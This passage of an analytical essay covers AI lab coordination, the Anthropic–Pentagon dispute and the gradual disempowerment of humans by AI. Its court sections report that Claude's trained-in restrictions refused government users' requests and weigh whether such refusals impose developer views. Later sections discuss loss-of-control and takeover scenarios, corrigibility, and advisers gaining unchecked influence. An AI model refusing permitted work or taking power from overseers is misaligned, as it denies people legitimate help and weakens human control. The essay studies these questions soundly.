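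*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the effect much lower. Its median estimate was that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thought this slightly too low. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks that one firm's restraint achieves nothing, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay and the estimate would probably be small even if Anthropic had no rivals. It mainly reflects how mild this form of restraint was. It also doesn't measure whether the delay served its purpose, and six weeks may be quite useful for securing a model's weights.

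At the same time, Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likened this to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Lifland was less critical and thought the promise would do more than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept it up. On the group's median estimates, continuing it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

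Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on frontier developers. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In September Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Lifland thinks that many years are necessary and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so an international agreement is probably necessary too. The collective-action argument is strongest for a delay of that length, because no company could slow down for years by itself and stay in front.

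Amodei answers this argument with what he calls the Race to the Top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, one firm's caution changes its rivals' payoffs. In the two-firm game, a racing firm would prefer caution only if racing lost it more than 4 points' worth of staff and customers.

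His evidence is his own account of a strategy that also serves his company. Others can check one case. Weeks after Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators, an accord between the White House and AI companies advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, though nothing proves that it did. The accord is only "morally binding", as Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported, so it adds no penalty for racing. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay at the front to pull its rivals upward with the most force, which makes them race harder. He thought this a bad trade if the safety standards at the "top" are still inadequate.

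### The lawsuit over slowing down together

A and B could escape the two-firm game by agreeing to be cautious, but in the United States such an agreement may be illegal. Within a day of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported it. On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, noted that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

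According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to one company slowing down by itself. In the game, they would let A accept 2 points but forbid it from arranging for 10.

Such a law has a good reason behind it. Two firms that agree to raise their prices are also escaping a prisoner's dilemma, and the law forbids the agreement because customers benefit when firms compete. The table above leaves out customers. An agreement to slow down could protect the public from a disaster or protect the leading companies from competition, and the firms' payoffs look much the same either way. Officials suspected that the companies wanted protection from competition. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies asking for both regulation and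 an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar view from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

Antitrust specialists were calmer, and most of those who responded for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers'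 society unsuccessfully defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practicing lawyer, argued that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

Joint research and shared safety standards therefore look fairly safe legally, but an agreement on pace is risky, and pace is what the two-firm game is about. The other way out is a binding rule, but President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported.

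### Who signed the Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text they signed, contains nearly the same argument as this section, that no state, company or international organization can manage all of these risks alone. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the signers were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

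The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign the Paris Call. Neither did Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. Google's absence is awkward for the DeepMind team, which had called broad agreement on standards "crucial" in its 2025 plan. More signers can still join, but joining commits them to little because the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported a French safety group's complaint that it lacks teeth. In the two-firm game, this is like A making a promise with no fine for breaking it while B makes no promise.

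### Misuse has the same problem

Events so far in 2026 support the argument. But as it stands, the argument doesn't justify DeepMind's exclusion of structural risk, because it applies equally to misuse, which DeepMind kept in scope. In the limitations passage of their plan, Shah and colleagues write that safeguards against misuse will reduce the risk meaningfully only if all frontier developers adopt them, because otherwise an attacker can switch to a less secure system. Most of their work on misuse therefore depends on rules or habits that DeepMind can't impose on its rivals, but the team did it anyway and left governance to others.

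One firm's work is therefore still useful, even though it can't fix the problem without everyone's cooperation. In the two-firm game, A's caution cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 10% even while B races. The difficulty is that A loses 4 points by being cautious.

A defender of excluding structural risk can reply that misuse safeguards at least have a known technical form. A developer can use refusal training, monitoring and access limits, and can hire people to try to break its defenses. Once one company has built these safeguards, others can copy them and a regulator can require them. Nobody has a comparable list of safeguards against a society gradually handing its decisions to machines. Shah and colleagues add that even deciding what counts as a solution may need a wider political debate.

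The reply is a good one, but it gives a different reason for the exclusion, which is that nobody knows what to build. A research agenda exists partly to deal with that problem, and DeepMind's plan includes plenty of work that has it. The team calls the complete removal of a dangerous capability from a model technically elusive, says that interpretability (the study of how models work internally) is still nascent, and admits that it might not be possible to make models fully resistant to users who try to trick them. Section 4.4 of the plan does leave approaches to structural risks to "future work".

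How much one company can achieve alone also depends on how completely its rivals replace what it gives up. For misuse, the replacement may be nearly total, because an attacker looks for the least protected model that is good enough. The same is true of a race to build the first superintelligence if the competitors are close together. Near-total replacement is much less obvious when someone is slowly coming to depend on one company's assistant by talking to it every evening, since that person isn't looking for the assistant with the fewest safeguards.

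## The case that private developers should not steer society

One company may be able to change how much people depend on its own assistant, even if it can't stop a race between developers. But even a company with all the power it needed would face the objection that the public never gave it the right to make such decisions. Suppose so many firms use one developer's AI that a single change to it would decide how many accountants keep their jobs. The developer's economists conclude that replacing a third of them would be best, because cheaper bookkeeping would help millions of small businesses. Even if the economists are right, the accountants could still ask why this company gets to decide, since they never chose it and can't vote it out.

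How much inequality, automation or persuasion a society should accept is a political question. People disagree about it partly because they want different things, so more research wouldn't settle it. An unelected company lacks *legitimacy*, the standing to make such decisions for others, which can come from their consent, a fair procedure or a public mandate.

The DeepMind team's remark that solutions may need a wider political debate rests partly on this argument. Shah and colleagues take a similar view of severity. They consider some harms clearly severe and others clearly not, and leave society to judge those in between.

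In a speech in Dubai in February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was less interested in killer robots than in "very subtle societal misalignments", where AI systems are out in society and things go horribly wrong without anyone intending it. That is close to a definition of structural risk. But he also stressed that the industry should not take the lead when governments write its rules, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI CEO Warns That 'Societal Misalignments' Could Make AI Dangerous* (2024), which reposted an Associated Press report.

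This position is convenient for a company because it leaves the hardest problems to others. That is a good reason to look at what companies do after adopting it, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Why good intentions are not enough

A good result may not justify someone's power to bring it about. In *Power and AI* (2022), Seth Lazar argues that anyone who exercises power has to justify what they use it for, how they use it and why they should be the one to hold it. In the accounting example, cheaper bookkeeping may be a good use of power, and the company could exercise that power carefully by publishing its reasons and hearing complaints. But it would still not have shown why an AI company should make the decision.

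Iason Gabriel, then a philosopher at DeepMind, applied a similar idea to the values that developers build into AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true morality and program it in. He considered three ways to find them. Developers could look for values that many moral traditions already share, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, as in John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" thought experiment. Or they could combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

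These methods can give different answers about the accountants. Human rights doctrine offers little guidance, since nobody has a right to one particular job. People behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be accountants, would probably want generous compensation before agreeing to the change. In a vote, small-business owners might outnumber accountants and approve the change without compensation. A company that picks the method therefore makes part of the political choice.

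### Imposing, refusing and informing

The legitimacy argument applies much more to some of a company's options than to others. A company *imposes* an outcome when it uses its position to decide something for people who have no practical way to avoid the decision, as in the accounting example. It *refuses* to contribute when it declines to supply something, such as a bookkeeping agent for firms that plan mass dismissals. It *informs* the public when it publishes what it knows, such as which accounting tasks its models can already do.

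The argument is strong against developers imposing their choices on society. It is much weaker against developers refusing work, because someone with no right to decide for others can still decide what to help with. It has almost no force against informing the public, since a political debate about automation goes better if the public knows what the developers know. But refusing comes close to imposing when the developer is the only possible supplier, and so does a public information campaign with a large lobbying budget behind it.

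Most technical research on structural risk would inform people or give them tools they could choose whether to use. So although the legitimacy argument is a good reason for DeepMind not to choose a country's level of inequality, it is a poor reason not to study how AI affects inequality.

The argument also applies to misuse, which DeepMind kept in its technical safety work. DeepMind's definition of misuse depends on the developer's intent, and so on the developer's view of acceptable use. This dependence is rarely controversial when a user wants to make a poison, but it becomes controversial when the user is an elected government and the use is legal.

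### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

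Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A manufacturer is in a good position to make that judgment, and telling a customer about it counts as informing rather than steering. On surveillance, the company also argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. This is closer to a political judgment about what the law should be, so the legitimacy argument applies more strongly to it.

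Amodei accepted much of that argument. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he granted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reported that he called it "the Department's prerogative" to choose contractors that share its vision. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

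Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to agree. When it did not, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower, and according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

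Hegseth was making the legitimacy argument, but he treated Anthropic's refusal as an attempt to impose its will. The facts mostly favor Anthropic on this point. Its two limits existed only in the contract, and it could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. Anthropic's refusal therefore could not determine whether the United States would build autonomous weapons. If the collective-action argument is right, the refusal probably changed little except who would supply the AI.

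The Pentagon's better argument was against suppliers selling with conditions. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. A supplier that must approve exceptions during an operation has some say in what the customer does, which it would not have if it had declined the sale. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, made his argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

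That is a fair distinction, but the Pentagon knew about the limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon, not Anthropic, wanted to change the terms.

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. The government had stopped relying on its main theory, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, based largely on the company's criticism in the press. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic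 for its speech. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not to punish its views on regulation. They wrote that weighing the risks was a job for the president and the secretary of war. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the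 designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

The judges were partly describing different things. The refusals the government's lawyers kept citing in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one for national security work. But the majority's concern about built-in restrictions is serious. A customer can break a contract term and argue about it later, while a refusal trained into the model imposes the developer's view immediately. If the worry is legitimacy, a developer needs more justification for training refusals into a model than for writing restrictions into a contract.

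Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy its AI elsewhere, but they disagreed about whether it could also exclude a company from its supply chain. The legitimacy argument is fair to companies only if they can actually refuse. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A company that refused could still inform the public, but according to Lin, the government had punished Anthropic for doing that too.

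Anthropic petitioned on October 13 for all the judges of the appeals court to hear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then the appeals ruling stands, and Anthropic's victory in California doesn't cancel it because that case concerned the other law.

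### Defaults are also choices

The main reply to the legitimacy argument is that a developer cannot avoid shaping society. Suppose an assistant has a setting that adds the best opposing argument whenever someone asks about politics, and only 5% of users ever change it. Then 5% of users see opposing arguments if the setting is off by default, and 95% do if it is on. Users are equally free either way, but the company has to choose a default. It faces similar choices about whether the assistant does a student's homework or coaches the student through it, and whether it encourages a lonely user to keep talking. Developers write many such choices into published rules for their models' behavior, while social media companies have often described their products as neutral.

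Also, when developers abstain, someone else has to make the decision, and may be less able to. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, compare this with the car industry before Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The industry preferred to blame crashes on reckless drivers, traffic enforcement and road design. These did matter, but so did the cars, which the manufacturers designed. Kroll and colleagues think much technical work on AI safety similarly passes responsibility down to front-line developers and consumers.

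The reply is correct that developers have to make some choices that affect society, but that doesn't entitle them to make those choices however they like. A default that users know about and can easily change imposes much less on them than a hidden one they can't change. The choices developers can't avoid are also limited to what their own products do, such as how DeepMind's assistant answers political questions, and don't extend to matters like a country's tax rates.

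### Asking the public

If developers must choose but lack the standing to do it alone, they could ask the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in their 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could vote on other people's proposed rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

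The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles, which overlapped by about half with the set Anthropic's staff had written. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The team then trained one model on each set. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise to Claude 3, released in 2024, about respecting disability rights.

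In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic methods for setting AI's rules. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond to sensitive requests, and compared their judgments with its Model Spec. They largely agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and decided against others.

A sample of 1,000 people is enough to measure a country's opinion to within about three percentage points, but nobody would accept a poll in place of an election, even if it predicted the result. In both exercises the company chose the questions, edited the answers and decided what to adopt. The exercises probably gave the companies better rules, and they are a good way to find out where staff and the public disagree. They did much less to answer Lazar's question about who should hold the power.

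A company could go further by letting an outside body run the exercise and promising in advance to adopt the result unless it was illegal or clearly dangerous. Even then, the participants would only be deciding how one company's chatbot behaves. The participants in these exercises did not decide how many accountants should lose their jobs, and no chatbot maker could give them that power.

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on October 30, 2026 that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the world lacks institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). The two surveys partly support him, because the public and the companies agreed on a good deal. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human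 oversight, which is close to what Anthropic wanted from the Pentagon. Catholic theologians had already filed a brief supporting the company. If an institution had authority over military AI, Anthropic could have argued for its two limits there instead of in a contract negotiation with the customer it wanted to restrain.

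## The objection from gradual disempowerment

Both arguments for leaving structural risk out of technical safety plans assign the problem to institutions, above all governments, and depend on governments remaining able and willing to act for the public as AI spreads. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that they will. It describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover.

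### Why institutions have served people

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. The paper calls a system aligned to the degree that it does so, and by this definition a government can be misaligned just as a chatbot can.

People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems need people. A coffee chain serves its customers because they have money to spend, and they have money mostly because other businesses need their work. A government needs taxpayers who are educated enough to earn. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Ideologies that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," co-author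 David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models' alignment, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit.

AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI could compete with people at nearly all thinking work. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will then be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Workers and employers will also stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to take over, much as the utilities in the earlier example stopped replacing their engineers. As the economy, culture and the state come to depend less on people, Kulveit and colleagues expect all three to drift away from what people want.

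Disempowerment would be faster where incentives are already bad. Media companies profit from holding people's attention, and AI can search for addictive content far more quickly than a human editor. People also can't count on one social system to correct another, because companies that profit from replacing workers could use their money to influence both governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

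If all three systems drift together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens. In the milder version, relative disempowerment, people may be rich and comfortable but have little say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. The paper treats a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survives.

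The claim that institutions serve people because they need them is only partly true. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies pay them pensions and politicians court them, largely because they vote. A defender of the paper can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that no country has yet had an electorate that nobody needs. That answer is fair, but without such a precedent, history can't settle the question.

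### A government that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion from wages and the spending they fund, and $20 billion from company profits. Citizens demand better hospitals, which would cost $5 billion a year. If the government refuses, some workers will strike and others will emigrate, and the revenue that depends on wages will fall by 10%, or $8 billion. Refusing would lose more than the hospitals cost, so even a government that cares only about money will build them.

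Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now collects $150 billion, with $135 billion from AI profits and $15 billion from wages. Citizens demand the same hospitals at the same cost, but refusing them now loses the government only $1.5 billion. The government can afford the hospitals more easily than before but has less reason to build them. Refusing becomes less expensive than building once wage revenue falls below $50 billion, and this change could happen without anyone noticing.

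Citizens can still vote the government out. But politicians may by then rely on AI to draft and interpret the laws, and a government with automated police has less to fear from protests. AI companies also have more influence over the government than voters get from their work. If the largest company pays $30 billion in taxes, the government would lose 20 times as much revenue if that company moved abroad as it would if the whole workforce went on strike.

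Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would only move the problem from the economy to the state. People who have lost their influence over the economy would then depend on the state, which could threaten to stop paying them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses the *rentier state* as its main evidence for this chain. This is a country whose government relies on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Such a government can act more independently of its citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so the source of revenue alone doesn't determine the outcome. Good institutions seem to help if they exist before the money arrives. However, an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and a government with capable AI might not, so the comparison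 could also understate the danger.

### A plan that can succeed and still fail

Nobody in the example misuses AI, and no AI disobeys. The companies' systems earn profits as their owners ask, and the tax office's systems collect what the law requires. Even if DeepMind's plan for misuse and misalignment worked perfectly, the citizens would still lose their hospitals and then their influence.

Shah and colleagues know of this argument, since they cite the paper as an example of structural risk. Leaving structural risk out is still awkward, because they describe their plan as an "approach to building AGI that avoids severe harm." If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the plan can prevent some severe harms but not all of them. Shah and colleagues have no duty to address structural risk, but they shouldn't imply that their plan is enough to make AGI safe.

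The usual meaning of "loss of control" obscures the gap. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that most definitions concern people who can't restrain an AI. The paper instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The citizens in the example have lost control in this sense because they can no longer get hospitals, even though every machine in the country obeys somebody.

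### Plenty of time, or very little

DeepMind's intent-and-time definition covers only harms that in principle leave "plenty of time" to act. But a core assumption of the same paper is that AI could plausibly automate research, including AI research, in a loop that speeds itself up. Shah and colleagues write that developers may then have "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react.

One forecast they cite has a median estimate of three years for AI to go from automating 20% of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it. Another gives a greater than 50% chance that AI will produce at least a century of technological progress in a decade. If society also changed ten times as fast, a shift that would normally take 30 years, or about seven presidential terms, would take three years, which is less than one term.

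The two passages are partly compatible, since the team considers acceleration plausible but not certain, and laws and habits usually change more slowly than software. But the plan is supposed to work even if AI progress accelerates. For misuse and misalignment, the team prepares for that case by having AI take on more of the safety work. It has no such preparation for structural harms. Slower progress would leave time to address those harms, but someone would still have to do the work.

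Having years left to object also isn't enough. In the tax example, citizens have the best chance of securing a lasting right to hospitals while the government still collects more than $50 billion from their wages. After that, they may still have decades to object, but with much less bargaining power.

### Whether aligned advisers would be enough

In the online discussion that followed the paper, one critic argued that AI aligned to individual people would help them foresee and avoid disempowerment. People would ask their AI systems where a proposed way of running a company or a country leads, and would reject it if the answer was that they would lose power. Shareholders, directors and voters all want to keep their power, so the critic expected self-interest to prevent most of the problem. The critic allowed that problems that need coordination might be different.

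Defenders of the paper doubted that leaders have that much freedom, since chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions as much as they steer them. They also doubted that an AI adviser would always help. An AI under government oversight might tell a citizen that the country needs drastic reform but refuse to help bring it about. A company that waits days for people to consider advice could lose to one whose AI simulates the whole discussion in seconds.

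One defender of the objection imagined two competing teams of people and AI. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible, and team B asks for the same on the condition that its people stay in charge. The defender expected team A to win but its people to lose control. The critic answered that team B's AI could compete just as hard and still let people decide how to use the power it gained.

The critic granted that B might first have to spend time making its AI trustworthy. Suppose this takes a month and either team could start the race up to three months ahead. B's chance of finishing first falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the extra month's work succeeds half the time, B wins with a trustworthy AI in 1/6 of cases. But the critic regarded this as the familiar problem of misalignment, which developers already work on, and expected it to delay B only once.

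A recurring loss would be much worse than a one-time loss. A team that falls 10% behind its rival once stays at 90% of its rival's resources if both then grow equally fast. A team that falls a further 1% behind every month has about 89% of its rival's resources after one year, 55% after five and 30% after ten. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

Good advice also doesn't produce agreement. In the two-firm game, both firms knew every payoff and raced anyway. An adviser would help more if it could negotiate a binding deal and check that others keep it, but less if people stopped checking its advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, so testing single answers before release would not detect this danger.

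The critic concluded only that if developers solve alignment, some people will probably keep control and could keep everyone else alive using few of their resources. The critic didn't think the typical person should find this reassuring. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The post adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and closed-minded. These replies weaken the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but they do little to defend DeepMind's exclusion of structural risk, because a handful of people could end up ruling everyone else without any of the failures that the plan covers.

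Better alignment would still make remedies easier to carry out, as Shah and colleagues point out. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a forum post, went further, arguing that corrigibility would solve the problem. Corrigibility usually means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off, but it matters which people. If the finance ministry's AI accepts every correction from the ministry, citizens are no better able to correct the ministry.

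Better alignment would make both the harm and the remedy easier. A ruler who can't trust automated police has to keep human ones, some of whom may refuse to attack a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems the state successfully controls won't challenge authority out of personal conviction. Successful alignment research would therefore remove one of the ruler's reasons to keep human police.

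### Whether people would resist

The paper gives little space to people fighting back, which Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers unrealistic. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback loops in gradual scenarios all make the risk worse, while real societies also react against new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. Countries also differ, and the European Union's labor protections may absorb the shock better than American institutions would. He expects futures that branch, reverse and jump. He also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social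 singularity, before the AI arrives.

His criticism makes the paper's smooth decline look less likely, but it isn't very reassuring. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters could bargain because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of need. Duvenaud had already described a future with more activism. He told Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of free time, governments could not tolerate the disruption they can cope with today. They would restrict protest, and they would no longer have to let people move freely to get to work.

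Jedlička's argument about timing is stronger, since people may resist while employers still need them. The reversals he expects also bear on whether the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A movement that won lasting rights early on would preserve a way to regain influence.

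But if the future branches, early decisions matter more, and developers make many of them. Jedlička's examples include choosing training data and alignment procedures, and deciding whether to release a model's weights. His critique therefore gives developers a reason to take structural risk more seriously, even though he thinks the best-known account of it is too simple.

### Owning the machines

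Wiblin also asked why people would lose power if they owned the AI systems and received the profits. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. As he understands it, the aristocracy still ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. He fears that people will become like figurehead kings, with legal title to an economy that they neither understand nor run. He admitted that he had no decisive argument and that people might keep a small income from that economy forever.

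The analogy to the aristocrats shows that owning the old economy doesn't guarantee control of the new one. But the aristocrats lost out to other people and kept their titles and estates for generations, so the analogy is a better guide to relative disempowerment than to absolute disempowerment.

He also worried about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. When people create their own wealth, one person can gain without anyone else losing. If they all depend on a fixed pot, they compete for it like baby birds, and the government has to judge whose way of life deserves the money. He granted that people could still gain together by winning a larger pot.

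Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He counts it as doom if more competitive beings replace people, even if those beings are interesting. If he thought such a future was good, his figure would be 5% to 10%.

He doesn't want developers to give up their existing safety work. He thinks research on sudden loss of control is massively underfunded, and that research on gradual disempowerment is even more neglected but much harder to make progress on. He thinks the most likely future combines the two, with people losing some influence gradually before alignment fails or AI takes over quickly.

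### What the paper asks of technical researchers

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. This partly supports DeepMind's team, which had no known remedy to put in its plan. But Kulveit's group lists work that could start now, much of which suits people who build and test AI.

Kulveit and colleagues want better measurements first. They propose counting AI's share of a country's income separately from the shares of labor and capital, which economists already track. They also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how much popular culture it produces. Developers mostly test models on science and mathematics, and Kulveit and colleagues want them to test whether a model can influence people emotionally, write persuasively or invent an ideology. For politics,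 they suggest tracking the complexity of laws, a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. Researchers have since begun to look for disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots, as in *Who's in Charge?* (2026).

The paper also asks at what point people's influence becomes critically weak. The threshold in the tax example was $50 billion, but nobody knows where such thresholds lie in real institutions. Two related questions are how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and how to measure whether a remedy works. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) addresses all three questions for armed forces, where people might hand over authority before anyone detects the loss. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, which would make the process easier to detect from trends over time.

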